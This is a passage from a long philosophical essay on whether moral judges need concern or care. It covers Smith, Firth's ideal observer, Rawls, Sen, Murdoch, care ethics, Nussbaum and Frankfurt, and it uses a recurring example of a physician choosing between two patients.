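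When one person has acted on another, the spectator has to enter into both their positions. He considers the motives of the person who acted and the gratitude or resentment of the person affected, and he will not fully share a victim's resentment if he finds that the person who acted had good reasons. Senator Sessions overlooked this two-sided empathy in 2009. The economist James Konow later ran experiments to test whether uninvolved people agree more about what is fair than people with money at stake.

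Smith turns to how we judge ourselves only after all this. He says that a person who grew up alone could no more think about the beauty or ugliness of his character than of his face. Other people serve as his mirror. Once he sees that they judge him, he learns to divide himself in two, so that one part examines the other's conduct as a fair onlooker would. In time he comes to want to deserve praise, which is different from wanting to receive it, and he can be content with his conduct even when nobody has noticed it.

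Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, warns against making Smith's spectator too kind. For Smith, sympathy is an exercise of imagination that lets us share any feeling, including anger and pride. He never defines the spectator as benevolent, but expects him to approve of benevolence because anyone who imagines receiving it will be pleased. Campbell reads Hume the same way. This seems right, and it limits the kind of concern that Hume and Smith kept in their observer. He has no settled wish for everyone's good before he looks at a case, but he is concerned, in the everyday sense, about what he sees when he looks.

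### The earthquake and the little finger

Smith did not think that concern for others could by itself overcome self-interest. He asks us to suppose that an earthquake has swallowed China, and to consider a humane man in Europe who has no connection with the place. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effects on European trade. Then he would return to his business or amusements as calmly as if nothing had happened. The prospect of losing his little finger tomorrow would keep him awake tonight, but he would sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen.

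Smith then asks whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. He answers that the thought horrifies us, and that no villain has ever been capable of entertaining it. So the man would feel the loss of his finger more strongly, yet would still give it up to save the hundred million. Something other than the strength of his feelings must explain his choice.

Smith thinks the man is stopped by his conscience, which Smith also calls "the man within", because benevolence is only a "feeble spark" and too weak to stop him. He sees because of his conscience that he is one person among a multitude and no better than any other. He is also moved by a love stronger than the love of humanity, the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of his own character, and would despise himself if he made the trade.

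In Smith's account, a man has a stake in being right because he would lose his self-respect by deciding wrongly, whoever benefited. Through imaginative concern, a judge understands how much other people stand to lose, and her wish to be worthy of approval makes her act on that concern even when doing so requires sacrifice. Neither attitude would be enough alone on this view, since a man can feel some concern about a distant disaster and still snore through the night, and a man who longed to be honourable but could not imagine anyone else's pain would not know what honour required.

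The wish to think well of oneself also has a weakness, which Smith describes in the next chapter, on self-deceit. We are partial when we examine our own conduct, both before and after we act. Beforehand we are too eager, and our passions seem reasonable and in proportion for as long as we feel them. Afterwards we are calm enough to judge fairly, but thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often look away from the evidence. Smith compares honest self-examination to surgery on one's own body, which takes a very steady hand. In the *Ladybill* case, a judge added a page of commentary to defend his own ruling, which showed how wanting to judge correctly can turn into wanting one's past judgment to be correct.

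Smith uses self-deceit as evidence against the philosophers who believed in a special moral sense. He argues that such a sense should judge our own passions best, because they are nearest to it, but that we actually judge them worst.

Smith's remedy for bias in our own case is to rely on general rules. We watch how other people behave when we have nothing to gain, notice what we admire and what disgusts us, and resolve never to do what disgusts us. A man in a rage may feel that killing his enemy would be small compensation for the insult, but he has already concluded from other people's quarrels that such killings are murder. The rule lets him rely on a judgment he made when he had no stake in the outcome. Hospital triage policies work similarly, because people write them before they know whether their own relatives will need a bed.

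### Firth's definition

Smith and Hume were mainly explaining how people come to judge as they do. Firth, in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), wanted to explain what moral statements mean. He proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. No such observer has to exist, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The reaction cannot be a belief that the act is right, because the definition would then be circular. Firth had in mind something more like experiencing the act as called for.

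Firth worked out the observer's attributes by asking why we reject some people as moral judges and trust others. Recusal rests on the same reasoning, as when a court removes a judge for owning shares in a company. Firth also observed that people sometimes disqualify themselves because they "cannot satisfactorily imagine or visualize some of the relevant facts". Courts never remove a judge for being unable to picture what an eviction is like, but Firth counted that as a defect too.

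| Attribute | What Firth meant | How the physician might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | She has not read the second scan |
| Omnipercipient | Pictures all those facts, and the results of every possible act, as vividly as if they were in front of him | She reads "may lose speech" and feels nothing |
| Disinterested | Has no desires that depend on which particular individuals are involved | She wants her brother to get the bed |
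| Dispassionate | Has no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, directed at particular individuals as such | She dislikes B for insulting her |
| Consistent | Always reacts in the same way to the same act | She ranks the patients differently at the end of a night shift |
| Otherwise normal | Is an ordinary human being in every other respect | She meets this condition |

The observer has to know all the non-moral facts because picking out the relevant ones would already take a moral judgment. His knowledge excludes moral facts because it would be circular to define what is right using an observer who already knew it.

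Firth uses "disinterested" more exactly than usual, to mean having no particular interests. Some properties cannot be described without a proper name or a word like "I", "here" or "now". Being my brother is such a property, but being in severe pain is not. A desire is a particular interest if it would weaken when the person stopped believing that its object had such a property, even if all their other beliefs stayed the same. Suppose the physician wants A to have the bed, and then learns that A is not her brother, because of a hospital mix-up at birth. If she now wants it less, though the charts have not changed, she had a particular interest. If she wants B to have the bed because he would suffer more without it, learning or forgetting his name would not change her desire.

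General benevolence passes this test, since the wish that everyone should flourish can be stated without names. The condition on emotions does not exclude it either, but Firth chose not to require it. According to Campbell, he thought it would be no logical mistake to give the observer love and compassion. He doubted, though, that they make anyone a better judge, as opposed to a better person. He wrote that their value to a judge "seems to lie in the qualities of knowledge and disinterestedness" that go with them, and he had already given the observer those qualities.

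Firth's account is the sharpest statement in the tradition of the view that a judge can do without concern. He accepted that compassionate people often judge well, but attributed this to what they know and imagine. If Firth is right, concern is a means of acquiring knowledge, and a judge who acquired the same knowledge another way would lose nothing by lacking concern. Martha Nussbaum is among the philosophers who disagree because they think the knowledge cannot be acquired any other way. Her "judicious spectator" keeps the emotions that Firth thought a judge could do without.

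Firth's definition also allows some prejudices. An observer could wish that tall patients lived longer than short ones, or prefer men to women, and still be disinterested in Firth's sense, because neither preference involves a proper name. Yet he would not be giving equal weight to equal interests. Being dispassionate would not remove the bias, since he need not hate any particular short person. Firth would have to hope that knowing and imagining everything would remove such prejudices. It might remove those that rest on mistakes or on a failure to picture the victims.

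### Vivid imagination and a calm mind

Firth's observer has to imagine every experience as if it were in front of him, yet remain dispassionate. That sounds impossible, because someone who vividly pictured B's terror as his breathing failed would surely feel something.

The contradiction mostly disappears under Firth's definition of "dispassionate", which excludes emotions aimed at particular individuals as such. The observer can be horrified by B's terror if he would be equally horrified by the same terror in anyone else. A surgeon who is moved by every patient but has no special attachment to any of them would count as dispassionate.

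The ideal observer is otherwise an ordinary human being, which leaves a psychological difficulty. Ordinary people who picture one person's suffering in detail tend to become attached to that person. The ideal observer avoids this only by picturing everyone's experience together and equally vividly, which no human being has ever done. It is hard to say how this would affect an otherwise normal mind, which seems at least as likely to break down as to stay calm.

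Jonathan Harrison, who published a commentary on Firth in 1956, thought the observer should not be dispassionate. Campbell reports that Harrison preferred Smith's spectator, whose sympathy stirs his passions. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, also argues for a passionate observer, partly because passion supplies a motive to act. The argument about motive is weaker against Firth, whose observer is part of a definition and never has to act. It has more force against anyone who hopes to appoint a judge on Firth's model, since a real judge needs a motive to examine the evidence.

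Firth's last condition, that the observer be "otherwise normal", probably also brings back the concern he left out of his list of virtues. A being that could picture every experience perfectly might feel no more about a child's pain than about the color of the wallpaper. It would be omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested and dispassionate, but it would not be an ideal observer, because normal human beings mind about pain. Other versions of the theory include concern openly. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that philosophers choose the observer's traits to remove common human flaws such as false beliefs and bias in one's own favour, and that these traits often include empathy.

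### Brandt's objections and Firth's reply

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher sympathetic to ideal observer theory, criticised Firth's version of it in 1955. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) quotes Brandt's list of its merits, which include explaining why our sympathies are properly engaged when we think about ethics, and why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people.

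Firth's definition refers to how *any* ideal observer would react, but Brandt favoured a relativist version, in which ideal observers may differ. He had some evidence that they would. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), a study of a Native American people in Arizona, he reported that children caught birds and played with them roughly, often injuring or killing them, and that adults saw little wrong in it. He looked for a factual disagreement that might explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. If people can agree on the facts and still react differently, perhaps two observers who knew all the facts would too.

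Firth's theory has a partial answer to the example. Knowing that a bird feels pain is different from picturing the pain as vividly as if it were in front of you, and few people anywhere have done that for a bird. Nobody knows whether people would still differ if everyone did.

In his reply, also in 1955, Firth defended the absolutist version. The main argument for it is that it preserves moral disagreement. If "wrong" meant "an ideal observer of my kind would object", then an American who called the children's game wrong and a Hopi adult who denied it could both be right, and they would not be disagreeing. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory for this reason. But the theory has a serious drawback. It requires all ideal observers to react the same way, so if one approved of the game and another objected, the game would be neither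 right nor wrong. Brandt's version avoids this result but gives up the single standard that Firth was trying to define. The choice between them depends on how alike human beings would be if they knew and imagined everything, which neither man could show.

Brandt also thought omniscience was more than the theory needed. He proposed a way to define the relevant facts without using moral terms, so that the observer would need to know only those facts. For example, a fact could count as relevant if learning it would change the observer's reaction. The physician would then need to know about the second scan, but not the weather on Mars.

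Omniscience causes a further problem, because ordinary people cannot tell how an omniscient being would react. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that nobody can take up Firth's viewpoint, whereas people must be able to take up Hume's general point of view if it is to settle their disagreements. Kawall replies that we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation, and that we can be confident an ideal observer would object to torture. Firth was also defining rightness, not telling people how to deliberate, so they can use whatever methods work, including talking to others who may notice their biases. This answers the objection for torture but helps less with A and B, where two careful physicians may disagree and each may believe that the ideal observer would agree with her.

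### Rawls on merging separate people

An observer who has imagined A's fear and B's fear equally vividly still has to decide between A and B. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that sympathy leads the observer to decide wrongly.

Rawls considered a definition that reminded him of Hume and Smith, on which something is right if an ideally rational, impartial and well-informed spectator would approve of it. He did not object to this definition, because it leaves open why the spectator approves. He objected to a spectator who approves out of perfect sympathy. This spectator imagines every life as his own, weighs all the pleasures against all the pains, and approves of whatever leaves the largest balance of pleasure over pain.

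Suppose a policy would spare 1,000 people a loss of 1 unit each but impose a loss of 900 on one other person. The sympathetic spectator feels 1,000 units of relief and 900 of pain, so he approves. That would be sensible if he were going to live all the lives himself, as a patient accepts a painful operation for many comfortable years. But the person who loses 900 gets nothing back. Rawls said this way of thinking mistakes impersonality for impartiality.

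The charge fits some later utilitarians better than it fits Smith. Smith's spectator compares one person's feeling with that person's situation, and never adds up a total. Smith discusses a sentry executed for falling asleep at his post. He accepts that the safety of the many may require the execution, but says it always seems too severe, whereas we welcome the execution of a murderer. A spectator who only added up benefits would not feel that difference. Smith also compares people competing for wealth to runners in a race, who may run as hard as they can but lose the spectators' support as soon as they trip someone. The spectators object on behalf of the runner who fell, however much the others enjoy the result.

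Rawls's own device does not rely on sympathy. He imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from each of them who they are, what talents they have and what they value. He calls these people "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests, though each has a large stake in the outcome. They are fair because they do not know which outcome would favour them. Rawls claimed that mutual disinterest combined with ignorance has much the same effect as benevolence, because each person, not knowing who they are, has to consider everyone's interests.

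The veil alone does not keep people separate, however. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device, in which an observer has an equal chance of being any member of society, and reached the utilitarian conclusion that Rawls wanted to avoid. Harsanyi regarded his approach as a modern restatement of Smith's theory. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people faces an average loss of about 1.0 without the policy and 0.9 with it, so she accepts it. Rawls argued that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning such probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. They would then reject the policy, because the worst loss is 900 with it and 1 without it. Much of the protection for the one person therefore comes from this rule of choice, which many economists find too cautious.

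Rawls explained why he did not simply make his parties benevolent. Someone who loves several people does not know what to do when their interests conflict, because her love for each favours that person. He suggested that she choose as if she were about to split into all the people she loves, each with a separate life to lead. This is a serious objection to relying on concern. Because she cares, a physician with two patients knows that both matter and may know how much each stands to lose, but she still needs a principle for choosing between them. The objection does not show that she could apply the principle well without concern, because Rawls's parties are choosing rules for a society and never have to notice that a patient winces when a nurse turns him.

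### Sen on observers from far away

Smith's spectator learns his standards from the people around him, and those people may be wrong. Soon after *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* appeared, the Scottish politician Gilbert Elliot asked Smith how conscience could ever oppose other people's opinions if it came from them. Smith revised the book in response, to show that a virtuous person could hold out against the disapproval of everyone alive. He gave more weight to the difference between receiving praise and deserving it, and he revised the same part again for the last edition of his lifetime.

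Smith knew how much custom can distort judgment. He wrote that the ancient Athenians allowed parents to abandon newborn babies to die, and that Plato and Aristotle, who might have been expected to condemn the practice, defended it. Both were intelligent men with no obvious personal stake, but nobody around them found it shocking.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen finds Smith's answer in his advice to look at our conduct from a distance and with other people's eyes. Sen takes "other people" to include people in distant societies, and calls this *open impartiality*. He contrasts it with the *closed impartiality* of Rawls's parties, who all belong to the society whose rules they are choosing. Rawls's veil of ignorance stops a citizen from favouring herself over other citizens. But foreigners whom the rules may harm have no say, and Sen doubts that the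 veil can expose prejudices that all citizens share.

Rawls could answer that the parties do not know their own values or the particular circumstances of their society, so they cannot bring its prejudices with them. That is a good reply for the imaginary parties, but it is less reassuring about the real people who have to work out what the parties would choose, because they may mistake a local custom for a general fact about human life. An Athenian philosopher, for example, could have done the exercise sincerely without considering the babies.

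Sen argues that outsiders may deserve a hearing because a decision affects them or because they can see something that insiders have missed. The second reason concerns their reliability and gives them no standing to decide. A visitor from Persia might have been right about Athenian infanticide without having any claim to govern Athens. The visitor would also have brought Persian customs. Sen's proposal checks one society's habits against another's, so it will miss whatever they have in common.

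Distance also has a drawback, which Smith himself described. An observer far enough away to have no stake and none of the local prejudices is in the position of Smith's humane man, who hears about the earthquake in China, makes some suitable remarks and sleeps well. He has every reason to be fair to the people there but little motive to find out what happened to them.

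## The argument that moral perception needs love or care, 1964 to 1995

From the 1960s, several philosophers argued that moral judgment consists mostly of looking closely at other people, and that people seldom do this without love or concern. Some made the stronger claim that a person who felt nothing for anyone could not fully understand a word like "cruel".

### A mother-in-law looks again

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in "The Idea of Perfection" (1964). A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, overfamiliar and childish. M always behaves well, so D never learns what she thinks, and Murdoch supposes that D has since moved away or died, so M's treatment of her no longer matters. M then admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and "certainly jealous",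 and decides to look again. She comes to see D as "refreshingly simple" rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile (quoted at length in Katsafanas 2024, *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*).

M learns nothing new about what D said or did. She finds different words for it, and each word both describes and evaluates D. Murdoch denied that anyone could remove the evaluation and keep a neutral description. If Murdoch was right, a judge with a complete list of D's actions would still have to work out what D was like.

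Murdoch called M's effort *attention*, a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil, by which she meant "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She thought that people usually see one another through fantasies that protect their self-regard, such as M's picture of her son as having thrown himself away on a silly girl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* distinguishes three ways for attention to fail. We may not notice that someone needs a closer look, be too absorbed in ourselves to take one, or look sincerely and still see mostly our own resentments. Murdoch wrote that "I can only choose within the world I can see", so choosing carefully afterwards does not help much.

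Murdoch asks us to suppose that M ends up seeing D more truly, but she accepted that such a change of mind could be a mistake. Katsafanas points out that impartial observers might have agreed with M's earlier opinion. The example therefore can't be evidence that love leads to the truth. Firth's dispassionate observer would also have dropped the jealousy, so part of M's improvement doesn't depend on love. Love seems to matter mainly because it leads M to look again, even though D is gone and nobody else would ever know.

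Murdoch was more critical of love in her novels. Julius King, in *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), loves nobody, yet he sees other people's vanity clearly enough to manipulate and harm them. Harriet, in *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine* (1974), is devoted and self-sacrificing, but she never suspects her husband's nine-year affair. When she finds out, she is tempted to call it a "scrape". If people are like this, love is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing others accurately.

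Scholars disagree about whether Murdoch would have accepted that conclusion. Cathy Mason reads her as defining reality by what a virtuous person could perceive. On this reading, Julius misses something real however well he predicts people's behaviour, and an unloving physician cannot see her patients fully. Katsafanas thinks Murdoch wanted us to see people both accurately and lovingly, and knew that these aims could conflict. The physician might then see her patients perfectly well and have a different fault.

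### Care as a way of finding out

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the American psychologist Carol Gilligan criticised Lawrence Kohlberg, who had ranked people's moral reasoning by how far it relied on universal principles. One of his test questions was whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Jake, aged 11, said yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also 11, looked for another way, suggesting that Heinz could borrow the money or talk to the druggist. She worried that if he went to prison, his wife might get sicker with nobody to help her. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought she had noticed, as Jake had not, that these people would have to go on dealing with one another.

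Amy's approach cannot settle every case. If there is only one bed and no other hospital has room, the physician still has to rank A and B. But Amy would probably be the first to call the other hospitals to find out whether they have room.

Gilligan associated Amy's way of thinking with women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, critics replied that the sexes do not differ significantly, that education explains the differences better, and that her sample was inadequate. These are good objections to the claim about women, but they don't show whether Amy or Jake understood Heinz's situation better.

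Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, wrote in *Caring* (1984) that the carer "receives" the other person's reality and feels with them, and that for a while their needs displace her own plans. Wilson (1988), in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?*, accepted that this attitude is important but argued that an ethics based almost entirely on it could not produce a moral society while men dominated women.

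Noddings's account also favours people nearby. She wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not respond to her care and she would have to neglect people who already depended on her. This is also a problem for care as a theory of knowledge, because if we learn what people need by meeting them and feeling with them, we know least about the people we never meet and may not realise how much we are missing.

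Fear can also make people attentive. The philosopher Claudia Card argued that women's caring is sometimes a survival strategy or misplaced gratitude towards men who have the power to abuse them. A woman who is afraid of her husband may become very good at reading his moods because she has a stake in them, even if she doesn't love him.

Lawrence Blum's "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991) examines noticing in everyday situations. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman standing with two full shopping bags. Both see her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John might well give up his seat if someone pointed this out, so he may be as willing to help as Joan. His fault is failing to notice the woman's discomfort. In another of Blum's examples, a taxi drives past a black woman and her daughter to pick up Tim, a white man, who gets in with relief. Because Tim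 wanted the taxi, he could easily overlook why the driver chose him. Someone as observant as Joan might have overlooked the reason too, if she knew little about how taxi drivers treated black passengers.

### Little's two claims

Margaret Olivia Little (1995), in *Seeing and Caring*, argued that concern contributes to moral knowledge in two ways. The more modest is that it directs attention, a role she called "pivotal though contingent". The argument for this *attention claim* goes roughly as follows:

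1. To judge a situation well, a person has to notice the details that matter morally.
2. Every situation contains far more details than anyone can notice.
3. What people notice depends largely on what they care about.
4. Therefore, people who care about others and about acting well notice the important details more reliably than people who don't.

The role is contingent because a person could notice the same details for some other reason, as Julius King does.

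Little's bolder claim is that nobody can understand moral concepts for herself without certain emotions and motives. The argument for this *understanding claim* is longer:

1. A person who fully understands that an act is cruel sees its cruelty as a reason to respond, for instance by stopping it.
2. No description in non-moral terms captures what all cruel acts have in common.
3. Therefore, nobody can identify cruel acts just by applying a non-moral rule. She has to see what counts as a reason in each case.
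4. Seeing something as a reason involves being disposed to feel and act accordingly.
5. Therefore, a person without such dispositions cannot understand cruelty for herself.

Beck (2023), in *Attending to the Full Moral Landscape*, explains the opening premise with Little's example of torture. One person sees only that torture is painful, while another sees that it is evil, because she takes the pain as a reason not to do it. For the premise about non-moral descriptions, Little compared kicking a dog, taunting someone, and forgetting to invite the neighbours' child to a birthday party. These acts are cruel in different ways and have little in common physically. The same feature can also count for an act in one case and against it in another. Fun is usually a reason to do something, but hunting animals is morally troubling partly because people do it for fun.

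Little compared a person who lacks the right emotions to someone who uses the word "green" correctly but has never seen the colour. She thought the moral case was worse, because someone without those emotions would also make mistakes about which acts were wrong. A person who cannot see green can identify it by measuring the wavelength of the light, but there is no comparable measurement for cruelty.

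The weakest step is probably the one from seeing a reason to being disposed to feel and act on it. A severely depressed doctor may know that her patient's pain matters, yet feel nothing and struggle to get out of her chair. She still understands what "cruel" means. Little's defenders could answer that she still has the disposition but her illness is blocking it, or that she learned the concept when she could feel. Either answer weakens the claim, because it allows a person to judge well while feeling no concern.

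The step about rules is also weaker than it looks, because people can learn patterns that they cannot put into words. Hatchery workers learn to tell male chicks from female ones largely through practice and correction, and many cannot explain how they do it. Even if there is no rule for cruelty, that would not show that only someone with feelings could learn to recognise it.

Even if emotions reveal reasons, they can also mislead. Beck applies Little's argument to the natural world, and describes a hiker who gets angry when she hears of plans to log the forest around her. For Beck, such feelings help reveal that the forest itself has moral standing. But people also get upset about damage to old cars, and few would conclude that cars have moral standing. We need some way to tell when an emotion reveals a reason. James Hutton argues that people with unreliable emotions can still gain ethical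 knowledge from them if they learn to notice signs that an emotion doesn't fit. M did this when she asked herself whether she was jealous. This took more than concern, because she had to treat her feelings as evidence that might be wrong.

### Whether friends see each other clearly

If concern improves perception, close friends should judge each other especially well. Stroud and Keller think that good friends ought to be biased in each other's favour, which suggests that friends often don't judge each other especially well. In an example from Keller's "Friendship and Belief" (2004), Rebecca is about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually poor. A stranger would expect hers to be poor too. Keller thinks that her friend Eric should be disposed to expect something better, even if his evidence is no better than the stranger's.

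Stroud, in "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006), imagined hearing that your friend Sam slept with someone and then cruelly ignored that person's phone calls. She thought a good friend would look for an innocent explanation and, if the story proved true, would describe what Sam did more kindly than a stranger would. M also chose a kinder description when she decided that D was spontaneous and not undignified. An observer who knew only that M's opinion had become kinder could not tell whether M now saw D more clearly or had become biased in her favour.

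Philosophers disagree about whether friendship requires bias. *On the Epistemic Costs of Friendship* argues that the demands of friendship sometimes conflict irresolvably with the demands of evidence. Cardiff University's *Friendship and Understanding* describes the opposite view, that friendship cannot require bias because bias would stop friends from seeing the truth about each other. This second view is an attractive account of what friends owe each other, but it doesn't establish how accurately they judge in practice.

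Troy Jollimore defended love against the charge of bias in *Love's Vision* (2011). He argued that love is partly a way of seeing, and that a generous observer may understand a person better than a detached one, because some good qualities take patience and sympathy to notice. A stranger who calls D vulgar after one dinner is not obviously more objective than M. But Jollimore also accepted that love is partly blind. A lover does not keep comparing the beloved with other people, or respond to similar qualities in them as he does to hers. Most of us would want that from a lover, but it is a serious fault in a physician with two patients, because she has to compare them.

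M's later opinion of D would deserve trust if M could also have reached an unfavorable one. If she had remembered D mocking a waiter, she should have been able to look again and conclude that D was unkind. She could do that while caring about D, but not if she were determined to think well of her.

### The case against impartiality

Iris Marion Young thought that people who claim to be impartial have blind spots, just as caring people do. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that the ideal of impartiality requires judges to set aside their feelings, their own position and the particular circumstances of the people they judge, which she thought nobody could do. In practice, the supposedly neutral point of view tends to be that of the groups already in power. The ideal also gives officials an excuse not to consult anyone, because an impartial official has supposedly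 taken everyone's interests into account. Young wanted the people affected to take part in the decision.

Her criticism is persuasive about many officials. A committee of healthy doctors might sincerely believe it was neutral while underrating life with a disability. But its mistake is to give disabled people's interests too little weight, which is itself a failure of impartiality. Young's argument therefore seems to support a more demanding impartiality that requires judges to listen. It also supports the affected people's reasonable claim to a hearing, even if the committee would have guessed their views correctly.

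Marilyn Friedman made a more practical objection in "The Impracticality of Impartiality" (1989). Philosophers tell us to imagine ourselves in everyone else's position, but we cannot check whether we have succeeded, because prejudices we haven't noticed may still affect what we imagine. She suggested looking for particular biases, such as a habit of taking men more seriously than women, and correcting them with other people's help. This is less ambitious than becoming an ideal observer, but a person can tell when she has made progress.

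Friedman pointed out that partiality works much better for people whose families and friends have something to give. If all parents favour their own children, the children of poor parents lose out, however much their parents love them. She therefore did not conclude that everyone should simply look after the people close to them.

### Nussbaum's judicious spectator

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wanted a judge who had feelings for the parties but no stake in the outcome. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she adapted Smith's spectator, using a person reading a novel as her model. Readers can care intensely about the characters and see each as a person with a complicated story, although nothing in their own lives depends on how the book ends. She also put this idea to lawyers in *Emotion in the Language of Judging* (1996).

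Nussbaum argued that emotions rest on beliefs and so are not mindless surges. On the traditional account she describes, someone who feels compassion believes that another person's suffering is serious, that it is not entirely that person's fault, and that something similar could happen to anyone, including oneself. Beliefs can be true or false, so a judge can examine an emotion before relying on it. Nussbaum held that the emotion must rest on a true view of the facts, including facts the parties have misunderstood, and must not come from the judge's own goals.

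These conditions would exclude the sister who wants A to have the bed, but they might not exclude a subtler bias. If compassion depends on believing that something similar could happen to oneself, a judge who has always been rich may feel little for a tenant facing eviction. She would then respond unequally even though she has no stake in the case and may have every fact right.

Nussbaum's example of a risky emotion came from *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989). A father had beaten his small son, Joshua, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage, and social workers had failed to step in. The US Supreme Court held that the state had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. Justice Harry Blackmun exclaimed "Poor Joshua!" in his dissent. Nussbaum thought critics were often unfair to him, but she accepted that readers might take the exclamation for an outburst unconnected to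 the evidence. Blackmun's pity was clearly justified, but it could not by itself settle whether the Constitution required the state to protect a child from his own father.

In *Law and Fancy*, a largely favourable review of *Poetic Justice*, West (1997) argued that Nussbaum had underestimated the dangers of sympathy. She focused on Nussbaum's discussion of Sissy Jupe, a schoolgirl in Dickens's *Hard Times*. Sissy's teacher tells her that only 25 people in a town of a million starve to death in the streets, and he expects her to be pleased. She replies that it must be just as hard on those who starved. When he tells her that 500 of 100,000 sea travellers died, she says that the percentage is nothing to their relations and friends. Nussbaum praised Sissy's answers and described intellect without emotions as "value-blind".

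Sissy is right that a low percentage does not comfort the bereaved. But she responds in much the same way to both figures, although the death rate at sea is 200 times the rate of starvation. Through compassion she sees that both problems matter, but not which is worse. Nussbaum noticed that 500 deaths in 100,000 was incredibly high for sea crossings, and she accepted that a society should tolerate a low risk of death for large benefits. West replied that by this point Nussbaum had adopted the teacher's way of thinking and disagreed with him only about the numbers.

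West's main worry was that sympathy commits us to the few people we can picture and can make us overlook a larger number we can't. She also doubted that novels do much to correct this. She had cried over a newspaper report of two children drowning in Chesapeake Bay, but she attributed this to having young children and being frightened of large bodies of water. She suggested that a cold judge needs more sympathy, while a warm-hearted one needs a rule that everyone counts equally.

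West's rule is sensible, but it works only on what the judge has already noticed. Suppose the physician in the small model who is concerned for A alone has missed half of B's harm. If she weighs everything she has noticed equally, she still puts A first. She would have to go back and look at B as carefully as she looked at A. Equal concern for both patients might make her do that, as might a rule that she spend equal time with each.

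### What an indifferent judge could learn from other people

A physician who cared about neither patient could ask people who did. The nurse could tell her that B winces when anyone turns him, and B's wife could tell her how he was last week. Some people in the hospital would have to care about the patients, but the physician making the judgment need not be one of them.

Relying on other people works less well when nobody has noticed anything or nobody speaks up. B says little and may have no visitors. The physician would also need a motive to ask, though a stake in being right could give her one. A checklist that required her to ask every patient about pain would help too, but only with harms its writers had thought of.

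An indifferent physician might still fail to understand what her patients tell her. The philosopher Peter Goldie imagined Irene, a scientist who knows everything about the dangers of ice but has never felt fear. Blaiklock (2023) compares her with Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows all the facts about colour but has never seen any. When Irene finally slips and is frightened, she may well understand danger in a new way, but it is less clear that she will give skaters better advice, because she already knew which ice would break. Similarly, the physician could learn from patients that losing speech is among the worst things that can happen to a person, and rank it accordingly.

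An indifferent judge would find new cases harder, because she would have no one else's judgment to rely on. If Little is right that no non-moral rule identifies cruelty, she should make more mistakes when a case differs from those she has learned about. Psychologists can test this prediction, and they have since studied people who seem to lack concern for others.

None of these arguments shows that every judge must feel concern. The case that concern is useful is much stronger, especially when nobody else will speak for the person at risk or nobody has thought to list the harm. Perhaps people would never have developed a concept of cruelty if none of them had minded anyone's pain, but an individual who doesn't mind can still use the concept that other people's feelings made possible. Concern is so common among human beings that it is easy to mistake for a requirement, since we seldom meet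 anyone who examines a stranger's suffering carefully for some other reason.

An indifferent judge who depends on other people's concern will also be affected by their partiality. If the nurses like A better, she will hear more about A.

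## Frankfurt on what caring is and what it can attach to, 1971 to 2006

Harry Frankfurt asked what caring is, whatever its object, and concluded that people can care about almost anything. Most of the philosophers who wanted a caring judge had in mind concern for people who deserved it, such as Murdoch's misjudged daughter-in-law or the boy in *DeShaney*. If Frankfurt was right, we learn little from knowing that a judge cares until we know what she cares about. He reached his view of caring over more than thirty years, starting from a paper about free will.

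### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. Someone who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't want it has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire not to have that desire.

With some second-order desires, a person wants to have a desire but not to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a therapist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Someone with a *second-order volition* wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He called a creature without them a *wanton*, and counted all animals and very young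 children as wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict may also want to avoid the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt said that the unwilling addict *identifies* with his desire to stop, which makes that desire more truly his own than the craving.

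Suppose that B has insulted the physician, and she feels like ranking him second. A wanton would act on her strongest desire. A physician who wanted to act from fairness rather than resentment would have a reason to recheck her ranking. But she could also identify with the resentment and decide that rude patients ought to wait. Frankfurt noted that second-order volitions need not be moral, and that people may form them capriciously. The ability to take sides among her own desires therefore helps a judge resist her biases or entrench them, depending on which desires she sides with.

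### Which attitudes are a person's own

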